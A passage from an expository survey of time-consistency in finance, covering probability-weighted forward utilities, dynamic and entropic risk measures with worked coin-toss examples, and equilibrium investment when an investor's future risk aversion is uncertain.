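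Her utility is then a zero-volatility forward utility for a market whose price of risk is κ times the true price. A logarithmic investor with κ = 1.5 holds 225% of her wealth in stock instead of 150%. An optimist's utility of a fixed sum also falls faster over time, because she thinks she is giving up better opportunities by not investing it.

The restriction removes much of the appeal of probability weighting. The permitted weights are above the true probabilities everywhere or below them everywhere, so they cannot exaggerate both the best and the worst outcomes. He, Strub and Zariphopoulou also prove that Karnam and colleagues' repair can keep an investor within rank-dependent utility only if her initial weights belong to this permitted family. Shaun Wang had proposed the same family for insurance in 2000.

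An investor who chooses her utility one period at a time has more freedom. In *Rank-Dependent Predictable Forward Performance Processes*, she takes her probability weights for the coming period as given and finds her next utility by solving an integral equation that extends the one for inverse marginals. If w(½) = 0.6 in the double-or-halve market, an investor with logarithmic utility holds 80% of her wealth in stock, and her utility at the next date is ln x − 0.148. She remains consistent because she values two periods by applying the one-period weights twice, so two rises get a weight of 0.6² = 0.36 whatever w(¼) is.

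### Dynamic risk measures

Banks and regulators often ask how much cash would make a position acceptable. A dynamic risk measure gives this amount, ρₜ(X), for each bounded payoff X at every date t. The amount must be zero for a payoff of zero and fall by m if the holder adds m in cash. If one payoff is at least as good as another in every case, its amount must be no higher.

Suppose a manager follows a common rule and judges payoffs by the average of their worst half. Payoff A is $10 if a first coin lands heads. If it lands tails, a second coin decides between $1 and $50. Payoff B is $11 after heads and $2 after tails. Before the first toss, the worst half of A is $1 and $10 in equal parts, which average $5.50, and the worst half of B is $2, so the manager picks A. After the first toss, the manager prefers B whichever way the coin landed, by $11 to $10 after heads and by $2 to $1 after tails.

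She can restore consistency by applying a rule one date at a time, so that today's value is the value of tomorrow's value. Cialenco (2016), in *Time Consistency of Dynamic Risk and Performance Measures*, identifies this recursion with the strong form of time-consistency. But the result may then depend on the order in which news arrives. Suppose that at each step she averages the worst three-quarters of the distribution. Payoff A is then worth $12.44. A payoff with the same distribution that pays $1 or $10 after heads and $10 or $50 after tails is worth $10.44.

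How many rules avoid this dependence and are still consistent? Kupper and Schachermayer (2009), in *Representation Results for Law Invariant Time Consistent Functions*, prove that there is only one family. Their theorem has these hypotheses:

- every date brings a new independent random draw from a continuous range (a standard filtered probability space);
- payoffs with the same distribution have the same ρ₀;
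- ρ₀(X) = ρ₀(−ρₜ(X)) for every t, which is the recursion;
- any payoff that loses a fixed amount with positive probability, and otherwise pays nothing, has a positive ρ₀.

A dynamic risk measure satisfies them if and only if, for some γ above −∞ and possibly infinite,

ρₜ(X) = (1/γ) ln Eₜ[e^(−γX)].

This is the entropic risk measure, the negative of the certainty equivalent for exponential utility. It equals the expected loss at γ = 0 and the worst possible loss at γ = ∞. It rewards diversification only if γ is not negative. If we assume this from the outset, the last hypothesis follows from the others.

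The proof starts from a toss that wins or loses a small amount ε. Some sure sum makes the toss exactly acceptable, and the entropic measure gives the same sum for some γ. Because the given measure depends only on a payoff's distribution, every later toss needs that sum too. By the recursion, a series of these compensated tosses has zero risk no matter when the holder stops. As ε shrinks to zero, suitable stopping rules reproduce the distribution of any bounded payoff as closely as we like, so the two measures agree on every such payoff.

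More rules can be time-consistent if adding cash need not lower the risk one for one. Kupper and Schachermayer show that a certainty equivalent that is continuous, strictly increasing in the payoff, dependent only on its distribution and time-consistent must come from an expected utility. They also assume that a bet to win or lose ε is worse than not betting if the chance of winning is small enough.

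For small risks, the entropic criterion is close to the mean minus γ/2 times the variance, so with γ = 0.01 it is a time-consistent approximation to the mean–variance investor's criterion. An investor who uses it holds $46.2 of stock in every period and every case, while the mean–variance investor wants $44.4 whenever one period remains.

Cialenco also describes weaker requirements, one of which is that a position acceptable tomorrow in every case must be acceptable today. The ratio of a payoff's mean to its expected loss meets a requirement of this kind but not the recursion. The worst-half rule does the same in the two-coin example, which shows how little the weaker requirement rules out.

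A consistent measure can still produce inconsistent decisions if its horizon moves. Cohen and Elliott cite the Basel II banking rules, which used a ten-day horizon for market risk and a one-year horizon for credit risk. Both rules relied on value at risk, the loss that a bank will exceed only with a given small probability. Value at risk is not time-consistent even with a fixed horizon.

### Not knowing one's future risk aversion

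An investor may expect her attitude to risk to change without knowing how. De Gennaro Aquino, Desmettre and colleagues (2025), in *Equilibrium investment under dynamic preference uncertainty*, let her risk aversion follow a random process that she observes, driven for example by her health or the economy. The final value of this process determines her utility function for final wealth. Utilities with different risk aversion have no common scale, so she converts them to money. She computes the certainty equivalent of her final wealth conditional on each possible final risk aversion, then averages a function of these certainty equivalents.

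Suppose that in the double-or-halve market she will judge her wealth after two periods by its logarithm or its square root, with equal probability and independently of the stock's returns. She learns which only at the end, and she maximises the plain average of the two certainty equivalents. Her best plan is to hold 68% of her wealth in stock at first, then 71% after a rise or 65% after a fall. One period later she has learned nothing about her preferences, yet she wants to hold 68% in both cases. Seen from the start, an extra 1% of wealth after a rise adds 0.62% to the square root's certainty equivalent but only 0.5% to the logarithm's, so her plan for that case gives more weight to the square root, the less risk-averse utility. Once the rise has happened, an extra 1% adds 1% to both.

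She could avoid the conflict by averaging the utilities instead of their certainty equivalents, since that gives an ordinary expected utility. But she would have to decide how many units of logarithmic utility equal one unit of square-root utility, and her choice would change her portfolio. If she averages the certainty equivalents, she avoids this decision but gives up time-consistency.

De Gennaro Aquino and colleagues therefore look for an equilibrium among her successive selves. With constant relative risk aversion at each level of the process, the equilibrium holding is the standard Merton term plus a term that hedges against changes in her own preferences. The hedging term's size and sign depend on the trend in risk aversion and on its correlation with the stock. The correlation matters because her final risk aversion gives information about returns. If she tends to become more cautious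 when the stock falls, then the stock has mostly done badly in the cases where she ends up cautious. The equations have no explicit solution, and the paper solves them with neural networks.

Forward utilities may also be random, but they use no certainty equivalents of this kind and remain time-consistent. De Gennaro Aquino and colleagues cite a 2025 result by Berton and co-authors on exponential utilities whose risk aversion depends on the state of the world. According to that result, exactly one way of predicting this risk aversion forward keeps the best strategy consistent over every horizon.
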